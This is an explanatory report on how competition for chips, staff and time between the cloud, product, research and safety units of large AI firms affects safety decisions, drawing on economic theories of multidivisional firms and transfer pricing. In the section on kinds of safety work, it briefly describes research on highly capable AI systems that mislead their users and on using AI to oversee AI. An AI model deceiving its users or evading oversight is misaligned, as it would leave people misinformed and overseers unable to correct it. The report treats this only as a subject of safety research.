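# How conflicts between commercial and research divisions in large firms affect frontier AI safety decisions

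## What cloud, product, research and safety units want

Google, Microsoft and Meta build some of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models but earn most of their money from older businesses. Google sells advertising and cloud computing, Microsoft sells software and cloud computing, and Meta sells advertising on its social networks. Economists call such a company a multidivisional firm, or M-form. Each division runs a business, and headquarters sets strategy and allocates resources. Headquarters here means the chief executive, the finance chief and the board, who decide between the divisions' competing demands.

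In each of these firms, one unit develops frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Some staff assess whether those models could do serious harm and work to prevent it. Before a launch, they need people, computing power and time that the commercial units also need, and headquarters decides how to divide these resources. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a useful comparison because it has no older business behind it.

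### The units and their measures

A cloud unit rents out computers, storage and AI models over the internet. Large customers sign up years ahead, so investors follow the backlog, which is the sales that customers have committed to but the firm has yet to deliver. Microsoft (2026) told investors on its July earnings call that its backlog of business contracts had grown 84% in a year to $678 billion, and that yearly revenue at Azure, its cloud platform, had passed $100 billion. Google Cloud is growing faster. Its revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its operating income roughly tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's report on Google's parent company, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Cloud managers can point to signed contracts, which gives them a strong claim on chips when they run short.

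A product unit builds products that people use directly, such as a search engine, office software, a social network or a chatbot. Headquarters looks at how many people use them, how often, and how much revenue this use brings in. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reported that paid clicks on Google's ads rose 8% from a year earlier and that advertisers paid 4% more per click. Together, these increases should raise revenue by about 12%, which matches Xinhua's figure for the search business. Microsoft counts seats, the paid user licences for its Copilot assistant (over 30 million by July), and tracks how quickly a customer's workforce adopts the assistant. Microsoft defines "high usage" as more than 80% of a customer's users being active in a month.

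A frontier research lab designs and trains the models. It usually judges them by their quality, measured by scores on tests of coding, mathematics and other skills and by comparison with rivals' models. Cost also matters. Nadella and Suleyman's *Announcing Copilot leadership update* set out a new structure for Microsoft's AI work in March 2026. In it, Satya Nadella, the chief executive, wrote that he wanted models with "real product impact, in terms of evals, COGS reduction", as well as progress at the frontier. Evals are tests of a model, here presumably of its performance, and COGS, the cost of goods sold, is what Microsoft pays to run its services. By July the company had reported that one of the lab's voice models cut chip costs in a business application by 89%.

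Labs also face pressure to meet deadlines. When Google changed the leadership of its Google DeepMind lab in August 2026, Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* also noted that the Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months behind schedule. Google did not attribute the change to delays.

A safety team tests models, designs safeguards and studies how future models might go wrong. Its product is avoided harm, which nobody can observe directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each release of a model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe, and that a good safety team halves that chance. Over ten releases, the firm has a 99.0% chance of avoiding a catastrophe without the team and a 99.5% chance with it. Headquarters will almost certainly see no catastrophe in either case.

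Managers therefore rely on counts of activity, such as tests run or problems found, which are hard to interpret. A rise in problems found may mean better testing or worse models. The downsides of safety work are much easier to see, such as a later launch, chips withheld from sale, or a product that refuses more requests. Much of the harm from unsafe models would fall on people outside the firm, and it would not appear in any division's accounts unless a court or regulator required it. Nadella's prepared remarks on the July call gave dozens of figures on products from Azure to Xbox. Perhaps the closest to a safety measure was the more than 50 billion Copilot interactions audited with Purview, but that is also a sales figure, because Purview is a compliance product that Microsoft sells.

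### Why scarce chips make the units rivals

All these units depend on compute, the processing capacity used to train, test and run AI models. Most of it comes from accelerators, chips built for AI workloads, such as graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. The same accelerator can serve a cloud customer, run a chatbot, train the next model or test that model for dangerous abilities. Microsoft's Maia 200 chip, for instance, runs models from both OpenAI and Microsoft's lab.

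*Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Alphabet's capital spending reached a record $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and that its free cash flow was negative $9.1 billion. Microsoft spent $41 billion in the quarter to June, about two thirds of it on short-lived equipment, mostly processors. This spending adds computing capacity slowly because data centres take a long time to build and connect. Within any one quarter, the stock of chips is roughly fixed, so computing time used by one unit is unavailable to the others.

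A safety team that asks for 1,000 accelerators for two weeks is asking for 336,000 chip-hours. If the cloud unit could rent them out at an assumed $3 an hour, the tests would cost the firm about $1 million in lost sales, plus electricity and staff. A lab that wants the same chips for training can promise a better model, and a product unit can promise more users. The safety team can promise a somewhat lower chance of an event that probably won't happen anyway. Economists have modelled how divisions lobby headquarters in this position. Headquarters may respond by setting a fixed order of priority, as Microsoft has done by placing its own applications and research ahead of Azure's customers.

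### Three kinds of safety work

The word "safety" covers jobs that have little in common beyond the name.

Researchers who work on controlling advanced models study how to keep a very capable system doing what people intend, even if it becomes able to deceive them. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a company account of its AI safeguards, describes an April 2025 paper on this problem. The researchers assumed that highly capable AI could arrive by 2030, considered systems that mislead their users, and proposed, among other things, using AI to help people oversee AI. It may be years before such work matters to any product on sale.

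Safety evaluations test whether a particular model can cause, or tends to cause, serious harm. Google organises its testing around "Critical Capability Levels", thresholds at which a model without safeguards could pose severe risks, for example by helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or by manipulating people. Before releasing Gemini 3, Google measured it against these thresholds. It also gave early access to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and obtained assessments from independent testers such as Apollo Research.

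Product safety concerns the harm that ordinary use can do, such as sexual content, bad medical information and failures to protect children. Google has a team that attacks its own products to find weak points, and the company counted more than 350 such exercises in 2025. That count measures effort, not how many children or patients benefited. Product safety is still the easiest of these jobs to measure, because users complain, journalists write stories and parents sue, so a headquarters that funds work with visible results will tend to fund it first.

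A firm may therefore spend heavily on child protection and very little on control research, or the reverse, and describe both as a commitment to safety. Meta provided a small example in October 2026, when it let go the staff it had hired four months earlier from Virtue AI, a start-up. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) called the start-up's field AI safety in one sentence and AI security in another. A Meta spokesman told Gold that the arrangement had not worked out and that the company's lab remained focused on "AI safety, alignment and frontier risk" (alignment means making a model's aims match those of its makers). An outsider cannot tell from this how many people Meta employs in any of these three areas.

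### Four kinds of safety decision

Conflicts between units come to matter for safety through particular decisions, and four kinds recur:

1. How much compute and how many staff safety work gets.
2. Who evaluates the models, and to whom the evaluators report.
3. When the firm releases a model, and with what safeguards.
4. Which customers and which uses the firm allows.

A firm can have one safeguard and still lack another. A large safety team does little good if it reports its findings to a manager whose bonus depends on the launch, and a strict review before release does not stop the sales force from signing a customer who poses a safety risk.

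Google's arrangements show how the second and third decisions can merge. A forum within Google DeepMind approves the release of models, while other reviews cover the applications that Google builds on them. The release gate, the approval a model or product must have before launch, is therefore inside the lab that made the model. The people there understand the model best, but they also want to release it. Above them is an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet directors (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person across the board). Google describes the council's role as giving "perspectives and recommendations", which does not include a veto.

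The fourth decision also covers other companies' models. Microsoft offers more than 11,000 models through its cloud, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so its cloud unit has to decide who may use them. The sharpest disputes have been over military customers. Axios reported in August 2026 that several Google employees had publicly said they resigned over an April agreement that lets the Pentagon use the company's technology.

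### How the companies are organised in December 2026

All the large firms have rearranged their AI units in the past year. At Google, Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the lab as a senior vice-president under Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Axios reported that some DeepMind employees saw the lower title as a further loss of influence for the once-independent unit.

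Microsoft separated its lab from its main AI product in March. Jacob Andreou took over the Copilot assistant and Mustafa Suleyman kept the models, each reporting to Nadella. Andreou also has a secondary reporting link, or "dotted line", to Suleyman. *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership* (Millward, 2026) describes another reshuffle on October 1, which put the managers of Office and Teams under Charles Lamanna, the head of the Copilot platform. Andreou's link to Suleyman remained in place. Suleyman was still in his post in late November, when *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026) reported his warning that AI that improves AI is a dangerous capability.

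Meta's frontier lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, grew out of a phone call between Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, now the chief AI officer. Meta also has an Applied AI unit. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit had 6,500 people in June and described anger among engineers whom the company had drafted to label data. Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious". OpenAI has a simpler commercial side but more unusual governance. Under the structure it adopted in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation controls the for-profit company that does the research and sells the products.

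| Company | Main commercial units | Frontier lab and its leader | Who stands over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Search and other advertising; YouTube; Google Cloud | Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu | Sundar Pichai |
| Microsoft | Azure; Office and Copilot; Windows; Xbox; LinkedIn | Microsoft AI, Mustafa Suleyman | Satya Nadella |
| Meta | Advertising on Facebook, Instagram and its other apps | Meta Superintelligence Labs, Alexandr Wang | Mark Zuckerberg |
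| OpenAI | ChatGPT; access to models for other businesses | No separate lab: research is the core of the company | Sam Altman |

In every row, the chief executive is the lowest-ranking person with authority over both the lab and the commercial units, so any dispute they cannot settle themselves has to go to the chief executive.

### The evidence and how it can mislead

Most of what outsiders know about these disputes comes from people with a stake in them. Earnings calls are the most regular source. Executives who mislead investors risk legal trouble, so the figures are mostly sound, but management chooses which to present and how to break them down. Microsoft's backlog grew by 84% with OpenAI's contracts included and by 25% without them, so a reader's view of the cloud business would depend heavily on which figure they saw. Growth rates also change quickly. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai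 (2026) reported growth of 17% in search revenue and 82% in cloud revenue. A quarter later, the figures were 12% and 103%.

Court filings are valuable because they include emails and messages that their writers never expected strangers to read. But lawyers select those messages to win a case, and the accusations in a complaint may not have been tested. Leaks have a similar weakness, and readers often cannot judge the source. For example, Axios attributed the view that Kavukcuoglu had successfully navigated Google's "complex internal politics" to one unnamed person, who may be well informed or may be a friend.

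Executives' own stories need the same care. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Meta's finance chief warned that failure in AI would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Zuckerberg and Wang told this story on a podcast after the company had made its bet on AI, and having overridden the warning makes them look bold.

People who resign in protest usually write from first-hand knowledge and sign their names. But they are few, they saw only one part of the company, and some have moved to a competitor. Colleagues who stayed because they thought the company was behaving well rarely say so publicly. A resignation letter is good evidence of what its writer believed, but weaker evidence of why the company's leaders acted as they did.

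Company reports are better on procedure than on results. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) opened a public consultation on a code of conduct for the lab's models, but the code is only a statement of intent until the lab has had to turn something down because of it. Google calls Gemini 3 its "most secure model yet" and names the forum that approves its models. Its description of the forum doesn't include how many releases the forum has delayed or refused, so an outsider cannot tell how strict the forum is.

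## How divisions compete for headquarters' resources

Economists and historians were studying how divisions compete for resources long before frontier AI models existed. Most of their theories concern investment money, but they apply fairly well to chips, because in both cases headquarters has to ask the divisions how they would use the resource.

### Why firms adopted divisions

After the First World War, large American manufacturers began to diversify into new products. Middle managers could not coordinate such different businesses, and top managers could not supervise them all, according to Willamette University's summary of the historian Alfred Chandler's work, *Chandler's Explanation of the Development of the Modern Business Organization*. The companies responded by giving each line of business its own division, a structure known as the M-form. Chandler argued in *Strategy and Structure*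 (1962) that the M-form's main advantage was that it freed the people responsible for the whole enterprise from routine work, as London Business School's *Strategy and structure redux* recounts.

The economist Oliver Williamson named the multidivisional structure the "M-form" in 1975. In the standard account, which draws partly on his work, division managers run daily operations because they know the details, but they stay out of long-range planning and resource allocation because they would steer money to their own units.

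General Motors (GM) was a standard example of the M-form, but during most of its best years it broke the rule that division heads should stay out of company-wide planning. Using executives' papers and internal memos disclosed in a 1949 antitrust suit, Robert Freeland found in *The Struggle for Control of the Modern Corporation* (2000) that GM's managers let division heads back into planning soon after setting up the textbook structure in the 1920s. In a 1945 letter, Alfred Sloan, who led the company for decades, praised a committee that approved policy and spending and included members from all five car divisions. Du Pont, the chemical company that owned about a quarter of GM's voting stock, wanted division heads out. GM finally adopted the textbook form in 1958, and its long decline began only after that. Freeland argues that the reorganisation put the finance staff in charge, which destroyed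 the divisions' consent and led them to resist.

GM's history alone can't settle the matter, because the company also faced foreign makers of small cars and, in 1973, an oil embargo. *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper and Henderson, 2014) discusses other causes, including GM's habit of treating suppliers and workers as interchangeable and its faith in well-defined financial criteria.

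Still, the dispute matters for AI companies because it concerns who attends the meetings where headquarters allocates chips. Division heads who attend will argue for their own units, but if they stay away, headquarters loses their knowledge and perhaps their cooperation. A safety team is worst off when the cloud and product chiefs attend without anyone from safety.

### Lobbying headquarters

Influence activity is effort that a division spends trying to sway headquarters' decisions instead of doing its own work. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed how it harms firms in a chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990). Managers waste time on lobbying and distort the information they pass up, so headquarters makes worse decisions. Rules that firms adopt to limit lobbying also block some good proposals.

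Headquarters has trouble keeping a promise to ignore lobbying. Suppose it declares in January that it won't reopen the year's chip budget. In June the cloud unit reports that a customer will sign a huge contract if it can have 10,000 more accelerators. If the report is true, the firm gains by breaking the promise, and headquarters has the power to break it. The cloud unit knows this in January, so it keeps lobbying.

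Headquarters also relies on information from the divisions that lobby it. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of the US Congress, which relies on the armed services for information about military needs and cannot separate real security concerns from personal ambition and rivalry between the services. A chief executive faces a similar problem when a safety team asks for chips. The team may have found a real danger, or its manager may want a bigger team, and the two requests would look much the same. The cloud unit may exaggerate as well, but headquarters can check its claims against its contracts.

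Firms can reduce lobbying by limiting what divisions gain from it. Some universities make each school fund itself from its own revenue, so a dean gains little by complaining about what other schools get. A ring-fenced budget, meaning money or compute that other units cannot claim, would similarly discourage lobbying over resources for safety work. But headquarters then couldn't reallocate those resources, even when that would be sensible.

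Headquarters finds it harder to keep a promise of independence than to keep to a budget. In late 1980 Tenneco, then America's largest conglomerate, bought Houston Oil and Minerals and decided to run it as an independent subsidiary. Houston paid its key people large production bonuses, but a Tenneco executive insisted on "the same standard of compensation" for everyone. Within a year, 34% of Houston's managers and 25% of its exploration staff had left. Milgrom and Roberts thought the most likely explanation was misjudgement at headquarters combined with envy in the other divisions, though they had no direct evidence of the envy. A company that buys a research lab with its own pay and customs may face the same problem.

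### Moving money to the best projects, or to the worst

In an internal capital market, headquarters moves money and equipment between divisions. Stein (1997) made the case for such markets in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*. Headquarters can take money from one division's project and put it into another's, while a bank can refuse a loan but can't move money between its borrowers' projects. Brusco and Panunzi (2005) quote Stein's summary that "headquarters' job is to pick winners and losers".

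Suppose a firm has $10 billion to invest and two divisions. One earns 20 cents on each dollar, for up to $8 billion, and the other earns 5 cents. If each gets $5 billion, the firm earns $1.25 billion. If headquarters gives the better division $8 billion and the other $2 billion, the firm earns $1.7 billion without raising more money from outside. Stein's model implies that headquarters may allocate money best when it oversees a small and focused set of projects.

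Under this argument, even a headquarters that perfectly picked the most profitable projects would fund safety work only as far as it saved the firm money.

Later economists asked why headquarters might pick losers instead. Scharfstein and Stein (2000), in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, built a model with self-interest at two levels: division managers work for a chief executive, who in turn works for outside investors. Each manager divides his time between running his division and improving his prospects elsewhere, for instance by accepting needless speaking engagements. Later the chief executive wants to keep him, because a replacement would produce less. He stays only if

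w + γθk(I) ≥ g(r)

Here w is a cash payment and θk(I) is the division's output, which depends on its productivity θ and its new investment I. The manager enjoys a small share γ of that output as a personal benefit, such as the pleasure of running something big. The value of the outside offer he has built up by spending time r on it is g(r).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that any manager can obtain an outside offer worth $3 million. The head of a strong division already gets $5 million worth of satisfaction from staying, so the offer gains him nothing. The head of a weak division gets only $1 million worth, so the chief executive must provide another $2 million to keep him. He also gives up less by neglecting his division, because it produces less. Managers of weak divisions therefore have more reason to play politics.

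So far this wastes time but doesn't misdirect investment, since the chief executive could pay the $2 million in cash, as investors would prefer. But paying cash hurts her more than distorting the investment budget does, so she gives the weak division extra capital instead. Scharfstein and Stein call this "socialism", because strong divisions subsidise weak ones. The distortion is worst when the divisions differ greatly and the chief executive's own pay depends little on performance.

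Rajan, Servaes and Zingales (2000) reached a similar result with a different argument in *The Cost of Diversity*. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary of their work, *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment* (1998), uses the example of Gucci's handbag and perfume divisions, which share a brand. Both divisions gain if both keep quality high, but either could cut quality and rely on the other's reputation. In the model, headquarters can secure cooperation only by moving money from the division with better opportunities to the one with worse. Money still flows to the better uses when the divisions have similar resources and prospects, but as these diverge, it can flow to the less efficient division.

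These models fit a struggling product unit better than a safety team. Headquarters may give such a unit chips that would earn more in the cloud business and prevent more harm in safety testing. A safety team resembles a weak division because it earns no revenue, and if its researchers can get jobs at rival labs, they might use that to bargain for more chips than a profit calculation would justify. But a team with no product or accounts of its own may not get to bargain with the chief executive at all.

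### Evidence from conglomerates

Researchers usually test these theories with Tobin's Q, a firm's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. A high Q suggests that an industry has good investment opportunities. If headquarters directs funds to the divisions with the best opportunities, divisions in high-Q industries should invest at least as much as independent firms in the same industries.

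*Evidence on the Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (Ozbas and Scharfstein, 2010) found that conglomerates' unrelated divisions invest less than independent firms of similar industry, size, age and profitability. The gap was larger where top managers owned little of the company, which is consistent with self-interest at headquarters being the cause. *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II* (Scharfstein, 1998) examined 165 conglomerates in 1979 and found that, compared with independent firms, they invested too little in high-Q manufacturing and too much in low-Q manufacturing. By 1994, only 53 of the 165 were still free-standing diversified conglomerates.

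The main objection is that firms choose whether to diversify. A company may buy unrelated businesses because its old industry is running out of opportunities, and it would look worse than its independent rivals even if headquarters allocated money perfectly. Maksimovic and Phillips (2006) surveyed the research in *Conglomerate Firms and Internal Capital Markets* and concluded that such self-selection can explain both the low market value of conglomerates and how they allocate resources.

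The data are also poor. Companies define their own reporting segments, and Villalonga (2004) pointed out that one segment can combine several activities. Maksimovic and Phillips cite her finding that the main database gave over 80% of segments an industry code that didn't match their largest industry. *Spin-offs, divestitures, and conglomerate investment* (2006) accounted for self-selection and errors in measuring Q, and found no evidence that conglomerates invested more efficiently after shedding divisions.

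These studies are weak evidence about Google or Microsoft. Their cloud, product and research units share chips and models, whereas Ozbas and Scharfstein studied largely unrelated divisions.

### Who really decides

A chief executive may have the right to overrule a lab but almost never do so. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority often lies with whoever has the information.

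In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to learn which project is best. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she prefers. If she isn't, she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because their interests overlap enough to make that better than guessing. The subordinate therefore decides with probability (1 − E)e. If E is 20% and e is 90%, he decides 72% of the time and she decides 20% of the time. In the remaining 8%, neither is informed and no project is chosen.

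Having too many subordinates or facing an urgent decision lowers E, the probability that a superior is informed enough to judge a proposal himself. Aghion and Tirole also suggest that the multidivisional form (M-form) itself gave division heads more real authority. Separate profit figures made it easier to reward them for results, and a superior has less reason to check on someone whose pay already gives him the right incentives.

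The more closely a boss checks projects, the more her subordinate expects to be overruled, and the less work he puts into finding good ones. He may also hide what he knows. For example, if her preferred project would give him 30% of the benefit of his own favourite, and he has a 90% chance of identifying that favourite, he does better if she stays uninformed.

At a release gate, a committee may have the formal power to stop a model, but if it sees only results that the lab prepared, a few days before launch, the lab has most of the real authority. A rival's launch makes this worse by shortening the review. Independent testers can help by giving the committee information that doesn't come from the lab. The benefit of adding more people with a veto is less clear. In Aghion and Tirole's discussion, several superiors with different aims may look harder at a proposal, but a clever subordinate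 may also play them off against each other.

### Rewarding the launch but not the test

Suppose an engineer prepares a model for release and also tests it for dangerous abilities. Everyone can see whether the model shipped on time, but hardly anyone can see how hard she looked for problems. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows that when two tasks compete for the same effort and the employer can measure only one of them, rewarding that task draws effort away from the other.

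In the simplest version, the engineer cares only about her total hours and enjoys working up to some limit, say 40 hours a week. On a fixed salary, she works 40 hours and divides them as her manager asks, because she has no reason to prefer either task. If the firm adds a bonus for progress towards launch, however small, she moves all her time to launch work, because it now pays more than testing and is equally tiring. If the product is worthless without testing, the best bonus is zero, even if she doesn't mind an uncertain income.

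Real engineers are less mechanical, and many care about safety for its own sake. Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general formula allows for partial competition between the tasks. If the firm can measure launch work perfectly and testing not at all, the best bonus for an extra hour of launch work is

B₁ − B₂ × d

where B₁ is the value to the firm of that hour, B₂ is the value of an hour of testing, and d is the testing time that the extra launch work displaces. If the two values are $200 and $300, and each extra hour of launch work displaces half an hour of testing, the bonus should be $50. An employer who ignored the testing would offer $200.

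Some tests make a product easier to ship because they catch faults that would have delayed it or annoyed customers. For those tests d is negative, and a launch bonus encourages them. Checking whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice may fall into this group, but research on controlling much more capable future models almost certainly doesn't.

One remedy is to split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, under some extra assumptions, an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with strong incentives only for the first. That is a good argument for a separate testing team whose pay doesn't depend on launches. But someone above both teams still has to choose between the launch team's date and the testing team's request for two more weeks. If investors judge the chief executive by revenue and product releases, he faces much the same incentives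 as the engineer.

A firm can also use rules where it can't use rewards. If it forbids any launch without completed tests, divisions gain nothing by skipping them, though the rule's effectiveness depends on how well the firm defines "completed".

### Why a large parent may buy more safety

Much of the same theory also gives reasons to expect more safety from a large company than from a small lab. The simplest is that a parent with a profitable older business can pay for years of research that earns nothing, while a small lab has to keep persuading investors. Matvos and Seru (2014), in *Resource Allocation within Firms and Financial Market Dislocation*, estimated that diversified firms' ability to shift funds internally offset 16–30% of the financial stress of the crisis that began in 2007. Alphabet's negative cash flow in the autumn of 2026 shows that this support has limits, but a lab without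 a parent doesn't have it at all. Headquarters' power to override a division can also improve safety, because a chief executive who takes a danger seriously can give the safety team thousands of chips that day, even if every commercial unit objects.

A large parent also has more to lose from an accident than an independent lab does. Suppose a lab is worth $50 billion and faces a 1% chance of an accident that would destroy it, and better testing would halve that chance. An independent lab should pay up to $250 million for the testing, which is 0.5% of $50 billion. If the same lab belonged to a company whose other businesses were worth $3 trillion and would lose 5% of their value in the resulting scandal, the accident would cost the parent $200 billion, and the testing would be worth up to $1 billion. The parent could also pay more in damages, which gives injured people more reason to sue.

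GM's Corvair gives some idea of how such damage spreads. The car was a late answer to small foreign models, and the campaigner Ralph Nader called it "unsafe at any speed". Freeland recounts that it brought GM millions of dollars in lawsuits, led to tighter regulation of the whole industry and cast doubt on the company's reputation for quality. GM built the car despite having a great deal to lose, so a valuable reputation doesn't guarantee caution.

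The way large firms pay their employees may help too. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that fast-food franchisees typically keep at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of the chain's own restaurants usually get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. This is because, they argue, a strong bonus would lead an employed manager to neglect things that are hard to measure, such as the restaurant's long-term value. By the same reasoning, a salaried researcher in a large company may feel less pressure to rush than someone whose wealth depends on a start-up's next product. But a start-up's owners also have a stake in its long-term value, which gives them reason to avoid disaster.

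The reputation argument works best for product safety, where the public notices the harm and can trace it to the company. If a firm cuts its research on controlling future models, outsiders may not notice for many years. A large parent company may therefore spend heavily on preventing embarrassing products and little on the dangers that control research addresses. Concern for its reputation can also tempt a firm to hide a problem instead of fixing it.

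### Five predictions

The theories are general enough to explain almost any outcome after the fact, so each prediction below comes with evidence that would count against it.

1. When chips run short, safety work and long-term research lose theirs before the cloud and product units do, unless headquarters has ring-fenced a budget. A safety team that kept its share through a shortage without such protection would contradict this.
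2. Headquarters breaks promises of resources or independence once they become expensive to keep. The best counterexample would be a promise that survived a large commercial temptation.
3. Testing shrinks as a launch date approaches, above all where the testers' managers are responsible for meeting the date. If independent testers lose time just as often, the cause probably lies with headquarters and not with the design of the testers' jobs.
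4. Committees with the formal power to stop a release seldom use it when they depend on the lab for information or have only days to decide. Refusals and long delays would count against this. A lack of refusals proves less, because a lab may fix problems before it asks for approval.
5. Large parents protect the public from visible product harms better than a company with a single business does, especially after a scandal that threatens their other businesses. If OpenAI does as well as they do, the argument for large parents loses much of its force. If OpenAI cuts safety work in the same ways as the larger firms, competition between divisions is probably not the main cause.

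## How firms price computing power they share internally

Headquarters could avoid some of the lobbying over chips by charging units for the computing time they use. A unit that pays for every hour has a reason to request only the hours it values, and headquarters doesn't have to judge its claims. This charge is a transfer price, which is what one division pays for something that another division of the same firm supplies. If the cloud unit runs the data centres, headquarters has to decide what the product and research units should pay it for computing time.

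### What an hour of computing costs the firm

Hirshleifer (1956), in *On the Economics of Transfer Pricing*, gave what became the standard textbook answer. Eden (2018), in *The Economics of Transfer Pricing*, explains it using a manufacturing division that supplies a distributing division. The firm earns the most by producing until the two divisions' combined marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) equals the revenue from selling that unit. The distributor will choose that quantity on its own if it pays the manufacturer's marginal cost.

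Marginal cost here includes opportunity cost, which is what a resource would have earned in its best alternative use. If accelerators would otherwise stand idle, an extra hour costs the firm little more than electricity, and the internal price should be equally low. If the accelerators are all busy and outside customers want them, the firm gives up a sale for each hour it uses internally, so the internal price should be the market price.

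Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud unit, lost sales in the summer of 2025 because it ran short of capacity for Bedrock, its main AI service. Customers including Epic Games moved to Google Cloud. ARPU's *Why Are Epic Games and Other Customers Leaving Amazon for Google?* put the lost revenue at tens of millions of dollars, citing internal documents that Business Insider obtained. Any suitable chips that Amazon's other units could have spared in those months were worth far more than they cost to run.

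In 1964 the economist J. R. Gould worked out how a firm should set an internal price when the market prices for buying and selling differ, as they usually do. Say a firm can rent out an accelerator for $3 an hour but would have to pay a rival $3.50 for one. If its own divisions don't need all its chips at $3, the right price is $3, because the firm can rent out the rest. If they want more than it has even at $3.50, the right price is $3.50, because the firm should rent extra chips. Otherwise, the right price is the one between $3 and $3.50 at which the divisions want exactly the hours available.

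Hirshleifer recognised that his rule fails when one division's costs or sales depend on another's, or when the outside market is missing or uncompetitive. Both problems arise in AI companies. A better model from the lab lets the cloud unit sell more, and only a few firms can rent out tens of thousands of advanced accelerators at once. Stanford GSB's *Use Weighted Averages to Determine Transfer Pricing* adds that the rule doesn't account for taxes or for how little headquarters knows. A multinational may set an internal price to move profit to a country with lower taxes, and that price is then a poor guide to what the chips are worth.

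### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a firm has 100,000 accelerator-hours that cost it $1 each, and outside customers will pay $3 for any of them. The product and research units each have some uses worth more than $3 an hour and some worth less.

| Use | Hours wanted | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Research, best uses | 20,000 | $5.00 |
| Product, best uses | 30,000 | $4.00 |
| Outside customers | Any number | $3.00 |
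| Research, other uses | 40,000 | $2.50 |
| Product, other uses | 30,000 | $2.00 |

The firm does best by allocating hours in the order shown in the table until they run out. Research gets 20,000, product gets 30,000, and the cloud unit sells the other 50,000. These uses are worth $370,000, or $270,000 after costs. An internal price of $3 an hour produces this result without any further decision from headquarters, because research and product will buy only the hours worth more than $3 to them.

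At a price of $1 an hour, the units want 120,000 hours, more than the firm has, so a committee has to ration them. If the committee considers only internal requests, the best it can do is refuse the product unit 20,000 of the hours it values at $2 each. Profit falls to $240,000, because half the firm's hours go to uses worth less than selling those hours outside the firm.

The committee may also not know which requests are valuable. If it cuts every request by the same proportion, the product unit can ask for 90,000 hours instead of the 60,000 it wants. Requests then total 150,000 hours, and each unit gets two thirds of what it asked for. The product unit gets its full 60,000, research gets 40,000, and profit falls to $230,000.

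### Cost, market price or negotiation

Charging internal buyers only the production cost is simple, but when chips are scarce it encourages buyers to ask for more than they need and makes the supplier reluctant to serve them. At an internal price of $1, the cloud unit makes $2 on each hour it sells outside and nothing on an hour it gives to research, so its manager has a reason to make research wait. *The Relevance of Project Cost Information in a Modern Pharmaceuticals Company* (Kirby, 2007) describes a remedy in which the buyer pays the production cost but the supplier gets credit for the market price. That would make the cloud unit more willing to supply research, but the other units would still ask for 120,000 hours.

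Headquarters also has to find out the cost. Baldenius (2008), in *Internal Pricing*, notes that the supplying division often sets or influences the reported cost and so inflates it. If a cloud unit claimed a cost of $2.20 an hour in a month without outside customers, the product unit would forgo uses worth $2 an hour, and 10,000 hours would be wasted.

An internal price can cover the purchase of equipment as well as its running costs. *Capacity Rights Full Cost Transfer Pricing* finds that some prices of this kind lead divisions to invest the right amount and use the equipment well, if headquarters pairs them with suitable rights to control capacity. For example, a lab that pays for a cluster of chips may need a say in who else can use it.

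Firms commonly base internal prices on market prices. *External and Internal Pricing in Multidivisional Firms* (Baldenius and Reichelstein, 2006) cites surveys in which 30% to 45% of firms did so. Robert Eccles of Harvard Business School interviewed more than 100 managers for research he published in 1985. Their greatest worry about market-based prices was that the final product would become too expensive to compete. The companies he surveyed gave internal buyers discounts of 5% to 40%.

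Such discounts can make sense even when internal and external sales cost the same to supply. To sell more hours, a cloud unit may have to cut its price for every customer. Perhaps it could sell 40,000 hours at $3.20 or 50,000 at $3. The extra 10,000 hours would then bring in only $22,000, or $2.20 each, and research would have paid $2.50. The right internal price is the extra revenue from selling one more hour, which is lower than the price customers pay. In the simplest case, when capacity is full, it equals

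p(1 − 1/ε)

where p is the outside price and ε is the percentage by which outside sales fall when that price rises by 1%. If ε is 5, internal buyers should get a 20% discount.

Baldenius and Reichelstein show that, when the supplier is short of capacity, a suitable discount always raises the firm's profit. When the supplier has spare capacity, a discount can lower profit, because the supplier may raise its outside price to make up for it. A manager at a chemical company complained to Eccles that the supplying division wasn't looking for more outside business. More sales would have lowered the market price, and with it the price the division could charge internally. Kirby quotes a related criticism from an accounting textbook, that pricing at opportunity cost rewards a division for keeping its capacity scarce. A cloud manager whose bonus depends on the unit's profit might therefore build too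 few data centres.

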